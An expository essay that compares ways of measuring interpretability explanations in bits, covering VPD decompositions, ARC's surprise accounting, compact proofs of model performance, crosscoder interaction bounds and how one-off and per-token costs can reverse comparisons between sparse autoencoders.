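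Bushnaq and colleagues justify the logarithm by counting bits. Rounding a component's numbers causes a small output error every time the component is active, so a frequently active component needs more precise numbers to keep the total error below a limit. If the error grows with the square of the rounding step, each number needs another half bit of precision whenever the frequency doubles. This is the usual ½ log₂ N rule, where N is here the number of tokens on which the component matters. However, they say they chose the formula largely by trial and error.

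### The leftover weights

VPD defines a leftover matrix for each of the 24 matrices it splits:

Δ = original matrix − sum of its components.

With Δ included, the sum equals the original weights by definition. Since Δ can have any rank, it could perform complicated computations, so VPD always assigns it an importance of zero. The random and adversarial tests may remove all or part of Δ, and training penalises the resulting change in output. The squared-error penalty also keeps Δ small.

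Removing only the leftover weights and keeping every component raises the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.72 nats per token. A receiver who wants the model's predictions therefore needs only about 0.014 extra bits per token to make up for the missing weights.

A receiver who wants the weights themselves needs far more bits. The mean squared leftover is 0.0000024 per weight, so a typical error is about 0.0015. We assume the original weights have a typical size of 0.02. The leftover then has 0.6% of their variance, and by the Gaussian formula, coding it instead of the original weights saves only 3.7 bits per weight. If the original weights took 8 bits each, the corrections would still take 4.3 bits each, or about 122 million bits for the 28 million weights in these matrices. The 39 million weights in the embedding, which VPD doesn't split, would have to be sent as well.

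### Removing the inactive components

VPD started with 38,912 components. After training, 9,972 of them had more than a negligible average importance, and about 205 were active on each token. The loss depends on what happens to the others:

| What remains in the model | Loss (nats per token) | Rise (bits per token) | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 0 | 100% |
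| All components, no leftover | 2.72 | 0.01 | 82% |
| Active components and random parts of the rest | 2.84 | 0.19 | 27% |
| Only components with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 0.33 | 12% |
| Only components with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 0.45 | 8% |

The fourth row applies to a claim that the 205 active components account for a prediction. These figures are rises in loss, so the KL charge could be higher. But they cover all 24 matrices at once, so they are more informative than a figure for an SAE at a single layer.

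Random removal does less damage than complete removal because, with thousands of inactive components, a random draw nearly always leaves about half of their combined effect in place. Random tests therefore almost never cover the case that matters most for a short explanation, in which nearly everything inactive is gone. Bushnaq and colleagues trained a second decomposition without the adversary and found that the adversary improves the loss most when little of the inactive part remains.

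Random draws also miss errors that add up. Suppose each of 10,000 inactive components changes a token's score by 0.01, half upwards and half downwards. In the original network these effects cancel. If we multiply each component by a random number between 0 and 1, the effects still nearly cancel, leaving a typical change of about 0.3. But removing exactly the components that lower the score raises it by 50, a weakness that training on random draws would barely penalize.

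VPD's adversary searches for such combinations by gradient ascent, adjusting how much of each inactive component to keep in order to maximize the output error. In the evaluation, it must use the same set of removals for 128 passages of text, which prevents it from exploiting accidents of a single input. The KL divergence was 0.83 nats, or 1.2 bits per token, after 20 steps. It reached 5.5 bits after 80 steps, 36 after 160 and 58 after 320. Specifying a token without a model takes 15.6 bits, so after 160 steps the receiver would need fewer bits if it ignored the damaged model.

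A longer search kept finding more damage, so none of these figures is a worst case. A report of the adversarial error therefore has to state how hard the adversary searched.

### How much adversarial removal to demand

Bushnaq and colleagues concede that their decomposition is less robust than they would like, but they don't think it should survive every possible removal. In some theoretical models of how networks store many circuits in few neurons, each inactive circuit adds a little noise. An unrestricted adversary could keep all the noise of one sign and remove the rest, as in our example with 10,000 components. A decomposition that most people would consider correct would then fail the test.

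They suggest asking which removals someone would actually make. For example, a researcher might remove the components that matter only for biology and want the model to behave normally on everything else. That removal is unlikely to line up the noise on many other inputs. They admit that they can't yet say how much robustness is enough, and that the inactive circuits are slightly involved in the output.

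This reply fits a two-part code quite well, since nobody needs to recover the outputs under every possible removal. If a receiver wants the original predictions and the results of 50 specified edits, we can add the KL charges for those 51 models. We then leave the adversary's result out of the sum and treat it as a warning about edits outside the list. But combining explanations of many prompts into an account of the whole network will require a long list of edits, and the 2026 results don't establish that VPD would do well on it.

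### The network that chooses the components

The loss terms also leave out the separate network that VPD uses to decide which components matter. Based on its published dimensions, this network has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the language model. It takes the language model's activations as input, so a receiver can't run it without the original model.

The sender could instead transmit the choice of components. Específying a set of 205 components out of 9,972 takes about 1,440 bits per token, nearly a hundred times the 15.6 bits needed to specify the next token. With that many bits, the choice of components could itself encode the answer. Bushnaq and colleagues report that almost perfect reconstruction is easy to get if they train the chosen components to reproduce the output and test no other combination, so they leave that objective out. The random and adversarial tests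 make it difficult to encode the answer this way, because they can restore other components and corrupt it.

### Loss units and bits

At the end of training, VPD's total loss was 24.62. About 24.0 of this came from the leftover weights, because their tiny squared error is multiplied by ten million. The two KL terms contributed about 0.41 and the penalties on active components 0.22. The total can't be read as a description length, because the leftovers hardly affect the predictions, as we have seen, and Bushnaq and colleagues say that the coefficient on their error can be much too large without doing harm.

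The training penalty of 0.22 for 205 active components comes to about 0.001 each, so training favors activating another component if that lowers the average of the two KL terms by more than 0.001 nats, or 0.0015 bits. Naming that component in a list would take 13.3 bits, more than 8,000 times as much. Such a small penalty makes sense if the aim is to drive the output error close to zero first and shorten the list second, which is closer to capping the error than to adding the error and the list length together. In an ideal case, with no noise or rounding and with inactive components that have no effect, SPD's developers expect even a vanishingly small penalty to be enough.

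Bushnaq and colleagues do count in bits when they merge VPD's rank-one components into larger ones. They use APD's formula, summed over a whole dataset. They distinguish a receiver who gets the full dictionary of components, followed by descriptions of many predictions, from one who gets a description of a single prediction and needs the actual numbers in its active components. They leave the dictionary out of the count because its length becomes negligible on enough data.

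A VPD component contains 1,536 or 3,840 numbers, depending on its matrix. At 8 bits per number, the 9,972 components in use take between 120 and 310 million bits, as many as the lists for roughly 45,000 to 110,000 tokens. Leaving these bits out therefore makes little difference to the total for the billions of tokens used in training, but a large difference for a few prompts. All 38,912 components take about 970 million bits, over four times as many as the matrices they add up to.

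The comparison is more favorable for the second receiver, because the 205 components active on a token take between 2.5 and 6.3 million bits, only 1–3% of the 226 million in the matrices. This is the strongest case for calling the result a short description, although the description still needs the embedding and a correction for the output. It also covers only one token at a time, and attention brings in components that were active on earlier tokens.

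### Comparisons with transcoders and between runs

VPD beat transcoders at every sparsity level Bushnaq and colleagues compared when each method replaced all four MLPs. They acknowledge that the comparison was arguably unfair, since VPD trains on the model's outputs and the transcoders had trained on activations. When they retrained the transcoders on outputs, VPD lost its general lead. The best transcoders raised the loss by 0.18 nats when every layer received its input from the original model, while VPD raised it by 0.32 to 0.42.

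But when those transcoders received inputs that already contained errors from earlier layers, the rise was about 2.9 to 3.5 nats. Transcoders trained with such inputs did much better on them, with a rise of 0.32 nats at best, but did badly on the original inputs. VPD's figure stayed in the same range with both kinds of input. Bushnaq and colleagues attribute its slightly larger error to its staying faithful to the network, because the transcoders had learned to compensate for one another's mistakes. For a bit count, only the test with accumulated errors describes a replacement that could run alone, and on that test the best transcoders and VPD are about level. However, VPD's selecting network needs the original model's activations.

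Unlike an SAE, VPD doesn't split its components further when given a larger dictionary. The number of components in regular use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 as the number available varied from half to four times the standard. The components themselves are less stable than their number. Across random seeds, the average similarity between a rank-one component and its closest match was 0.28, where identical components score 1 and untrained ones score 0.01. The directions that the components write had an average similarity of 0.48, compared with 0.81 for transcoders trained on activations in the usual way.

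Bushnaq and colleagues reply that a network may have many equally good decompositions, and that agreement between seeds matters less than faithfulness to the mechanism. That could be right, but it fits poorly with what Goodfire, the company behind VPD, says in its *Paper Summary*. Goodfire writes that when components meet its conditions, it is "confident that we've found real, computational structure". One condition is that the components sum exactly to the original network, but they do so only when the leftover matrices are included, which the summary doesn't mention.

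## Charging for the unexplained part of a single stated behaviour

In the accounts so far, the receiver has to rebuild a layer's activations, the network's predictions for a whole text, or its weights. Often, though, a researcher wants to explain only one fact about a network, such as that it always answers TRUE or that it rarely makes mistakes. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, charges for the unexplained part of such a fact in bits. Jason Gross and his collaborators, whom ARC funded, instead turn the explanation into a mathematical proof, and whatever the explanation leaves out weakens the proof's guarantee.

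### Surprise accounting

ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, a post from 2024, scores an explanation by how surprising the behaviour still is once we have it:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation.

The first term counts how often the explanation "just worked out" for no apparent reason, or equivalently how many free parameters it has. The second is −log₂ of the probability that the behaviour would happen by chance, given the facts in the explanation. Both are in bits, so we can add them.

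ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true/false inputs. Each half of the circuit takes the same eight inputs and combines them in pairs, through seven AND or OR gates, into one value. A last gate combines the two values. The wiring looks random, but the circuit outputs TRUE for every input.

With no explanation, we treat each output as a fair coin toss. There are 2⁸ = 256 possible inputs, so 256 TRUEs in a row carry 256 bits of surprise.

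A first explanation is that the last gate is an OR. Stating this takes 1 bit, since the gate could have been an AND. An OR gate gives TRUE for three of its four input combinations, so each output now carries log₂(1/0.75) = 0.415 bits. The total is 1 + 256 × 0.415 = 107.25 bits.

The next pattern is in the NOTs. Each half has 15 places where a NOT could stand, eight at the circuit's inputs and then four, two and one further along. At the first eight places, one half has a NOT exactly where the other has none. At the remaining seven, the halves agree. Describing this pattern takes 15 bits, one per pair of places. The two halves therefore start from opposite values. If we assume that the AND and OR gates are random, each layer removes half of this opposition, because two corresponding gates preserve it when they differ in type and destroy it when they are the same. The correlation between the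 halves goes from −1 to −0.5, −0.25 and then −0.125 at the last gate. This raises the chance of TRUE to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.78125, and the total becomes 16 + 91.17 = 107.17 bits, a saving of less than a tenth of a bit.

The last pattern is that wherever one half has an AND gate, the other has an OR. Describing this takes 7 more bits, one per pair of gates. By De Morgan's laws, "not (A and B)" is the same as "(not A) or (not B)", so the bottom half is the negation of the top half. Since a statement or its negation is always true, no surprise remains.

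| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation (bits) | Chance of TRUE | Remaining surprise (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 50% | 256 | 256 |
| Final OR gate | 1 | 75% | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Final OR gate and NOTs | 16 | 78.1% | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Final OR gate, NOTs, ANDs and ORs | 23 | 100% | 0 | 23 |

ARC suggests judging whether a better explanation might exist by comparing the total with the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour. The circuit's designer drew the top half at random, copied and negated it, and joined the halves with an OR. ARC concludes there is no more structure to find, unless this construction was accidentally redundant.

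By our count, 16 bits are enough to explain why the circuit is always TRUE. If we add a NOT to both inputs and the output of an AND gate, we get an OR gate. So whatever AND and OR gates the bottom half contains, some arrangement of its 15 possible NOTs makes it the negation of the top half. It takes 15 bits to specify that the NOTs are where these gates need them and 1 to specify the final OR, and this leaves no surprise. The other 7 bits in ARC's explanation describe how the designer happened to draw the circuit, which doesn't affect whether it is always TRUE.

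### How this differs from minimum description length

Surprise accounting closely resembles a two-part code, and a reader of the post asked how it differs from minimum description length (MDL). The author replied that MDL selects a model for a set of data, while surprise accounting evaluates an explanation of a model we already have. If we take the 256 inputs and their TRUEs as the data, MDL would choose a circuit that ignores its input and outputs TRUE. If the circuit had to consist of gates, MDL might choose "x₁ or not x₁". Both circuits predict every output correctly, but neither explains why the original circuit always outputs TRUE.

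The lookup tables discussed earlier had the same problem, because they matched a narrow target without describing the mechanism. ARC avoids it by letting an explanation use only facts about the given circuit, and counts more bits for facts that would be less likely in a random circuit.

The receiver's position also differs from the earlier accounts, where a receiver with the network's weights could compute every output, so there was nothing left to send. Here the receiver can see the whole circuit from the start, but the total without an explanation is still 256 bits, because those bits measure coincidence and don't have to be sent.

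The two ideas are connected if we make the circuit itself the target. Each half has 7 gates and 15 places for a NOT, which take 22 bits to list, and the final gate adds one more bit, so the full circuit takes 45. A receiver who knows that the bottom half negates the top half, and that an OR joins them, needs only the 22 bits for the top. Not counting the bits needed to state this rule, this saves 23 bits, the same number that ARC charges as the surprise of its full explanation.

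Both also depend on an assumption chosen beforehand, which ARC calls a reference class. In the example, the assumption is that every gate and NOT was equally likely to be present or absent. The post's author wants to allow several reference classes, including subjective ones that match no precise probability distribution, and he concedes that much of the accounting remains ambiguous or informal. This hardly matters for 15 gates, but we would need to know what a "random" network is before we could charge for any regularity in a trained language model.

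### Proofs measured by computation

ARC's two terms correspond to a proof's length and the tightness of its guarantee. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied how these trade off in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Each of their proofs consists of a program that computes a minimum accuracy from a network's weights and a written argument that this minimum is correct for any weights. The argument is short, so they measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) the program performs.

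The experiments use 151 small transformers trained to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks have one attention head and no MLP, and average 99.92% accuracy. They work by attending more to larger numbers and copying whatever they attend to. The brute-force proof doesn't use this mechanism and instead runs the network on all 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs.

The first shortcut requires only a little understanding of the network. Because the network gets its answer by attending to one number, the proof can check only inputs with at most three different numbers and assume the worst case for their order. The computation grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. Shorter proofs also use the fact that attention rises with a number's size, almost regardless of which number comes last. They check fewer cases and assume the worst case for the rest.

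We can put the guarantees into bits with a rough calculation of our own. Suppose the receiver predicts that the network always finds the largest number, and the sender has to mark the inputs where it doesn't. If the receiver knows only the guaranteed accuracy, she has to allow for that many errors:

| Proof | FLOPs | Guaranteed accuracy | Bits to allow for marking errors, per input |
|---|---|---|---|
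| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 0.009 |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 0.27 |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 0.88 |
| Sub-cubic, with a cruder bound on sums | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 1 |

The cubic proof uses about four million times less computation than brute force, but its allowance for errors is about 30 times as large. This is still a very good trade-off. Going by the published counts, someone with no understanding of the network could use the same amount of computation to run it on only about four of the 16.8 million inputs, and would have to assume that it fails on the rest. When Gross and colleagues extended the task to 20 numbers, brute force would have taken about 2¹⁴⁸ FLOPs, while the cubic proof guaranteed 88% accuracy in under two minutes.

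Even with the last column, length and error can't be added, because FLOPs are not bits. We can rule out a proof that is both longer and looser than another, but we can't choose between the cubic and the sub-cubic proof without a way to convert between length and error. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for scoring explanations from any method on both accuracy and simplicity, which again gives two separate scores.

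Counting FLOPs also favours different explanations than counting bits does. Gross told Filan in *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* that a compact proof compresses the computation of running the network on every input, not the network itself. A sparse substitute can be much larger than the network and still need less computation on each input. The transcoders for Gemma 3 4B, which took many times more bits than the MLPs they replaced, might therefore do better when measured in FLOPs. The time spent finding the explanation isn't counted, just as training an SAE added no bits to its message.

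### How harmless error becomes expensive

Researchers usually test an explanation by removing the parts of the network it leaves out, or by setting those parts to their average values. Gross and colleagues instead assume that those parts take whatever values hurt accuracy most, which they call pessimal ablation. A guarantee requires this assumption, but the assumption can make a trivial unexplained part count as a large one.

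The attention scores in their networks come from a product of four matrices. In the network they examined most closely, this product is almost entirely one simple pattern, with a strength (singular value) of about 7,440, compared with about 15 for the next strongest pattern. They separated the main patterns from each matrix and then had to bound how much the leftover matrices could change the relative scores of two numbers. Multiplying out the leftover matrices gives the exact answer, but a shorter proof has to avoid some or all of that multiplication.

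On the scale of these scores, the main pattern adds about 7 for each step from one number to the next. Dividing by 7 therefore gives our own estimate of how far apart two numbers must be before the leftover certainly cannot reverse their order:

| How the proof bounds the leftover | Bound | Steps between numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply everything out | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiply out part of the product | 5.67 | 0.8 |
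| Bound one matrix at a time | 97.06 | 14 |
| Use only the overall size of each matrix | 2,732 | 390 |

The leftover never actually changes which of two numbers gets more attention. With the third bound, we could no longer rule out such a change for numbers up to 14 apart, and with the fourth we couldn't rule it out for any pair, since the numbers only go up to 63. Going from the second bound to the third lowered the guaranteed accuracy from about 64% to 29%. The network and the explanation stayed the same, and only the amount of computation spent on the leftover changed.

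Four small matrices are easy to multiply out. Gross told Filan that the difficulty comes with larger networks, which have nonlinear steps between the matrices. A proof would then have to consider every way those steps could interact, which soon takes as much work as running the network on every input.

### A proof built from a crosscoder

Gross and colleagues wrote their proofs by hand for one task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to construct such a proof, in principle, from any crosscoder, a model whose features reconstruct a network's activations at many layers.

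Let aₙ be the true activations after layer n, and let fₙ be the function that the layer computes, so that aₙ = fₙ(aₙ₋₁). Let u be the list of feature activations and Wₙu the crosscoder's reconstruction at layer n. We want to bound the error εₙ = ‖aₙ − Wₙu‖. If we pass the previous layer's reconstruction through the real layer and compare both sides with the result, the triangle inequality gives

‖aₙ − Wₙu‖ ≤ ‖fₙ(aₙ₋₁) − fₙ(Wₙ₋₁u)‖ + ‖fₙ(Wₙ₋₁u) − Wₙu‖.

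The first term on the right is error inherited from the previous layer. A layer's Lipschitz constant Kₙ is the largest factor by which it can increase the distance between two inputs, so this term is at most Kₙεₙ₋₁. If we call the last term δₙ, the new error made at this layer, then

εₙ ≤ Kₙεₙ₋₁ + δₙ.

After two layers the bound is K₂K₁ε₀ + K₂δ₁ + δ₂, and each further layer multiplies all earlier errors again. This is the same worst-case build-up as in our earlier example with 18 components.

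The new error δₙ still depends on the particular input. Bounding it separately for every token would take as much work as running the network, so the proof considers one feature at a time. Let gᵥ(uᵥ) be the effect that feature v would have on the layer's output by itself. Then

δₙ ≤ ‖fₙ(Wₙ₋₁u) − Σ gᵥ(uᵥ)‖ + ‖Σ gᵥ(uᵥ) − Wₙu‖.

The last term compares single-feature effects with the crosscoder's decoder, and a verifier can compute most of it once per feature. The other term, which the paper calls feature interaction, is the error from treating features as if they acted separately. In his conversation with Filan, Gross estimated that bounding interactions would take one run of the network for each pair of features. The proof also has to contain the feature list for every token. With 20 of 1,536 features active, as in the paper's main experiments, and 7 bits per value, each list takes about 350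 bits by our earlier formula.

For MLP layers, the paper makes the interaction term explicit. Several features contribute to a neuron's input, and the proof keeps only the largest contribution, which comes from the "dominant feature". For every other feature, it charges the size of the contribution times the strength with which the neuron writes to the output. Suppose three features contribute 3, −1 and 0.5 to a neuron that passes on positive inputs unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The neuron outputs 2.5. Keeping only the dominant feature gives 3, so the error is 0.5, but the charge is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 because the proof doesn't assume that the two smaller contributions partly cancel.

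The name "interaction" is slightly inaccurate, because this charge can be positive even when the features don't interact. If the three contributions were 3, 1 and 0.5, the neuron would simply add them up, but the charge would still be 1.5. The paper also tested a standard measure that separates joint effects from individual ones. Removing features by that measure gave similar results, though the measure takes far more computation.

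### Training for smaller interactions

Because the charge is easy to compute, the researchers added a version of it to the crosscoder's training loss as a penalty. They tested this on a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. In an ordinary crosscoder, the dominant feature supplied an average of 30% of the total size of the contributions to a neuron. The penalty raised this share to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction loss, and to 80% with an increase of about 20%.

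They then kept only the dominant feature at each neuron, chosen separately for each token. In the model's second layer, a crosscoder trained with a moderate penalty retained 63% of its full reconstruction's performance, while the ordinary one retained 10%. In automated checks, the features were about as easy to describe in words as before.

These results show that the features in an ordinary crosscoder overlap at the neurons more than they need to. But the 80% and the 63% come from different crosscoders, and the one that reached 80% had a penalty five times as strong. Its full reconstruction recovered only half as much of the model's performance in that layer as the ordinary crosscoder's did, so a 20% rise in reconstruction loss came with a much larger loss in the outputs. Performance here is loss recovered against a zero baseline, which we can't convert into bits without the underlying losses.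 Loss recovered also fell with depth, from above 0.9 in the first layer to 0.13 in the last, even with all the features in place.

For comparison, the neurons in a small network that performs modular addition are known to combine a sine and a cosine component. In that network, the reconstruction broke down once the dominant feature's share passed 60%. When a neuron needs two features, the penalty can't remove one without making the reconstruction worse.

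None of this yields a useful guarantee for a whole model. *Interactions between crosscoder features* reports that the bound for an individual MLP layer is somewhat informative, but that the bound for the full model is vacuous, allowing errors so large that it rules nothing out. The proof is also incomplete, as it includes only a first analysis of attention and does not cover the normalisation steps.

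### Worst-case and average-case prices

ARC thinks that guarantees of this kind are unworkable for large networks. A proof has to bound every way in which the parts of a network could interact, including interactions unrelated to the behaviour, and it is hard to prove that structure is absent. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, though everyone expects it. ARC therefore makes a best guess, assuming that there is no structure beyond what someone has pointed out. It calls the result a heuristic explanation, and anyone can revise it by pointing out more structure. For the network that finds the largest of four numbers, ARC reports that such an estimate came much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did.

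This suits a two-part code better than a guarantee does, because a sender has to correct only the errors that a network's explanation makes, not those it might have made if every leftover had combined in the worst way. Counting worst-case error would also distort comparisons between methods, since a method could look bad only because nobody had found an efficient way to bound its leftover.

An average-case estimate can be too low, and we can't tell this from the estimate alone. When Gross and colleagues replaced the entries of their leftover matrices with random numbers, the largest difference in scores was about 1.31, give or take 0.13. The real value of 1.85 is about four standard deviations higher, so the leftover matrices have some structure. They suspect that training allowed larger errors among the larger numbers, where the runner-up is usually further away. The underestimate does no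 harm here, and it is much closer to the real value than a bound of 97.

The error is larger for the Boolean circuit. If we know the NOT pattern and assume the other gates are random, we estimate that the circuit outputs TRUE for 200 of its 256 inputs, but it does so for all of them. Surprise accounting registers the problem, because 91 bits remain, but only because we already know all 256 outputs. If the behaviour is a rare failure that nobody has observed, there is no leftover surprise, so we get no warning. The danger is greatest when someone has deliberately hidden the structure. ARC expects that explanations will have to develop alongside the network during training, partly to catch backdoors.

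The best evidence so far for average-case estimates comes from networks where the assumption is true by construction. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) start from the distribution of a network's inputs and track how its means, correlations and higher-order statistics change from layer to layer. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, this method predicted the average output more accurately than sampling with the same amount of computation, in some cases by a factor of over 100. Its advantage was even larger for rare events. But these networks have random weights, and the unexplained parts of interest are in trained networks.

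Gross told Filan that the two approaches could be combined by proving what the structured parts of a network do and using random sampling or a heuristic estimate for the rest, though he added that this is not how ARC views its own work. Filan suggested computing a random selection of entries in the leftover product, which would avoid assuming that the entries themselves are random. Gross liked the idea but had not worked out what bounds it would give. In the conference slides for *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), he and his colleagues also list the option of fine-tuning the network until the leftover is small enough to bound with little computation. That would make the proof easier, but the proof would apply to a slightly different network.

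## Checking an account before comparing two methods

We need the same eight entries for both methods to check a claim that one explains a network in fewer bits than the other. A blank entry often leaves out something that could reverse the result, though it doesn't by itself make the comparison wrong.

| Entry | What it should state | What a blank usually hides |
|---|---|---|
| Target | What the receiver must recover, and on which inputs | An easier task, such as one prediction instead of a layer's activations |
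| Data and number of tokens | The text described and its length | A length that suits one of the methods |
| One-off cost | Bits for the dictionary, any encoder the receiver needs, and frequency tables | A dictionary larger than the network |
| Per-token cost | Bits for the names, values and number of active features | L0 standing in for bits, which makes wide dictionaries look free |
| Residual price | Bits to correct the error, or the limit below which error is free | Error reported only as a percentage |
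| Original parts kept | Weights, frozen attention and error nodes taken from the network | Most of the computation |
| Coding scheme | The code and the precision for every part | A better code for the favoured method |
| Cost of labels | Bits to say what the parts mean, and to correct what readers get wrong | Parts that nobody can read |

Two methods with different targets can't be compared, even if the other seven entries are complete. Bushnaq and colleagues, for example, try to shorten a description of the weights in use. A total of 1,400 bits for an SAE's description of activations doesn't measure the length of that description.

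Of the accounts discussed so far, Fel and colleagues' comes closest to filling in the table. But their description of the calculation doesn't give N, the number of tokens over which they spread the dictionary's bits. With 8,192 blocks, their formula adds about 125 more bits per token for a dictionary of three-direction blocks than for one of single directions if N is a million, but less than 2 more if N is 100 million. They describe the minima in their curves as shallow, so a difference of 125 bits might well move the minima.

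### How the number of tokens decides the result

Suppose method A takes 200 million bits once and 1,500 bits per token, including the residual. Method B takes 2 billion bits once and 1,400 per token. These numbers are invented, and both methods have the same target. B starts 1.8 billion bits behind and gains 100 bits on every token, so the totals are equal at

1.8 billion / 100 = 18 million tokens.

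| Tokens in the text | A, bits per token | B, bits per token | Shorter message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,700 | 3,400 | A, by 50% |
| 10 million | 1,520 | 1,600 | A, by 5% |
| 18 million | 1,511 | 1,511 | equal |
| 100 million | 1,502 | 1,420 | B, by 5% |
| One-off cost left out | 1,500 | 1,400 | B, by 7% |

A's developers could test both methods on a million tokens of new text and report that A halves the description length. B's developers could spread the bits for the dictionaries over the 100 million tokens they used for training and report that B shortens it by 5%. Both calculations would be correct. Leaving out the bits for the dictionaries would in effect assume an endless text, which is the best case for B.

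The break-even point is also uncertain. In the GPT-2 calculation, rounding in a published FVU could shift the result by about 40 bits per token in either direction. If the figures for A and B were each uncertain by that much, B's advantage could be anywhere from 20 to 180 bits per token, and the break-even point anywhere from 90 million down to 10 million tokens.

The original network also limits the range of text lengths for which B is the best choice. If the network compresses to 85 billion bits and each token of the text takes another 17 bits, its total falls below B's at about 60 million tokens, so B would be the best choice only between 18 million and 60 million tokens. Researchers can let readers choose the length by reporting the one-off and per-token bits separately.

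### Curves that cross

Changing how much error we allow can also reverse a ranking. In another invented example, a narrow dictionary has 1,024 features and a wide one has 65,536. With 7 bits for the value, an active feature takes 17 bits in the narrow dictionary and 23 in the wide one. Suppose each additional active feature removes 5% of the remaining error that the dictionary can remove. The narrow dictionary lacks rare features, so its error can't fall below 10%, while the wide one has no such limit.

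| Bits per token for the feature list | Error, narrow dictionary | Error, wide dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 59% | 64% |
| 400 | 37% | 41% |
| 700 | 21% | 21% |
| 1,200 | 12% | 7% |

The narrow dictionary is better for a rough description because its features have shorter names, but the wide one is better for an accurate description because it has features for the details. Comparing them only at 400 bits or only at 1,200 would therefore be misleading.

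When we count the bits needed to send the residual, the wide dictionary is better for a receiver who wants the exact activations. With 768 coordinates and the Gaussian formula, its 1,200-bit list saves about 280 bits more than it uses, while the narrow dictionary never saves more than about 175. But the narrow dictionary is better for a receiver who accepts an error of 30% and wants no corrections.

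Dunefsky, who had worked on transcoders, raised this problem on LessWrong while discussing Ayonrinde and colleagues' description-length method. He asked whether the error curves of different SAEs cross. An SAE whose curve was always lower would clearly be better, but if the curves crossed, the better choice would depend on the bit rate or the acceptable error. He thought crossing was more likely and might be useful, since one SAE could give a coarse picture and another could fill in the detail.

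Ayonrinde also expected the curves to cross if every token had to use the same number of bits, but said the group hadn't tested this rigorously. A single SAE that could vary its bit rate might avoid the problem, and Ayonrinde preferred to look for that rather than build a set of SAEs with different resolutions.

Later experiments give some support to both views. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability* (2025) comes closest to testing Ayonrinde's idea. It trained one SAE to work with any number of active features up to 128, and compared it with SAEs trained separately for 32, 64 and 128. The single SAE reconstructed activations at least as well as the others throughout that range. Above 128, one of the competing designs kept improving up to 512 features, so the ranking could change there, although few people use that many.

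*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) found no crossing when it compared two ways of enforcing sparsity in a small artificial network. SAEs that keep a fixed number of the strongest features had the better trade-off at every L0 tested. With about 9 to 13 active features, their error was roughly a tenth that of SAEs trained with a penalty on the activations. Both kinds had 128 features, so naming a feature took the same number of bits in each, and the main reason for the crossing in our example was absent.

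Both experiments used L0 instead of bits. Fel and colleagues counted bits, and their result favoured blocks at all four allowed errors, from 1% to 20% of the variance. The curves may still meet for the design whose best block size was sometimes a single direction.

If two curves cross, the error level has to be chosen to suit the explanation's purpose. Fel and colleagues chose theirs by rounding the vision model's activations more and more coarsely and measuring how well simple classifiers could still use them. Performance at recognising and outlining objects hardly fell until about 20% of the variance was lost. Depth estimation kept 95% of its accuracy only up to a loss of about 10%. If our two invented dictionaries had to meet these limits, they would be about equally good for the first two tasks, but only the wide one would be accurate enough for depth estimation.

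### Different codes for the two methods

A method's explanations can also appear shorter because they use a better code. We estimated earlier that switching from a uniform code, which gives every feature a name of the same length, to an entropy code could shorten the GPT-2 SAE's feature lists from 1,405 bits per token to about 1,029. This would save 27% of the bits without changing the SAE or its error.

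This could easily decide the comparison between A and B. Suppose 600 of A's 1,500 bits per token are for feature lists in the uniform code, while B's 1,400 bits were already calculated with an entropy code. If an entropy code shortened A's lists by 27% too, A would take about 1,340 bits per token. The frequency tables might add a one-off 50 million bits, but A would still have the shorter message for a text of any length, so B's advantage on long texts would have come entirely from its code.

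*Communication Complexity of Universal Features* (2026) measures how many bits it takes to describe an SAE's features well enough to compute each function in a family within a given error. It uses a strict uniform code, which gives an index of the same length to every combination of features the SAE is allowed to use, including combinations that never occur. For example, if two of 64 on/off features are active, there are 2,016 allowed combinations, so the index takes 11 bits. If the SAE only ever used 32 of those combinations, a code designed for them would take 5 bits.

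The paper compares the SAEs with an encoder that matches each noisy observation to the nearest of a known list of prototypes. This encoder needs only enough bits to name a prototype, and it can meet the error targets, so noise alone doesn't seem to explain why the SAEs need more. But some of the difference may come from the counting rule, since the count for the SAEs includes unused combinations and the list of prototypes has no unused entries. The uniform index is a legitimate code, with the advantage that nobody can fit it to the data afterwards. We can fairly use it to compare one SAE with another, but we shouldn't compare its result with an entropy from a different paper. If the published figures allow only a uniform count for one method, we should use a uniform count for the other too.

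### Bits for understanding the parts

The last entry in the table is the hardest to fill in. Gauderis and colleagues divide the length of an explanation into two terms:

L(explanation) = representation complexity + interpretation complexity.

Representation complexity is the number of bits needed to state the parts and how they connect. Interpretation complexity is the number needed to relate those parts to concepts a person already has, so it differs from person to person. Gauderis and colleagues prove that the sum of the two is an upper bound on the length of the shortest version of the explanation.

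Their parsimony criterion follows from this sum. A decomposition with simpler parts improves the explanation if and only if

decrease in representation complexity ≥ increase in interpretation complexity.

This only rearranges the statement that the new sum is no larger than the old one, so it is hard to disagree with. But to apply it, we need a number for interpretation complexity, and Gauderis and colleagues don't give one.

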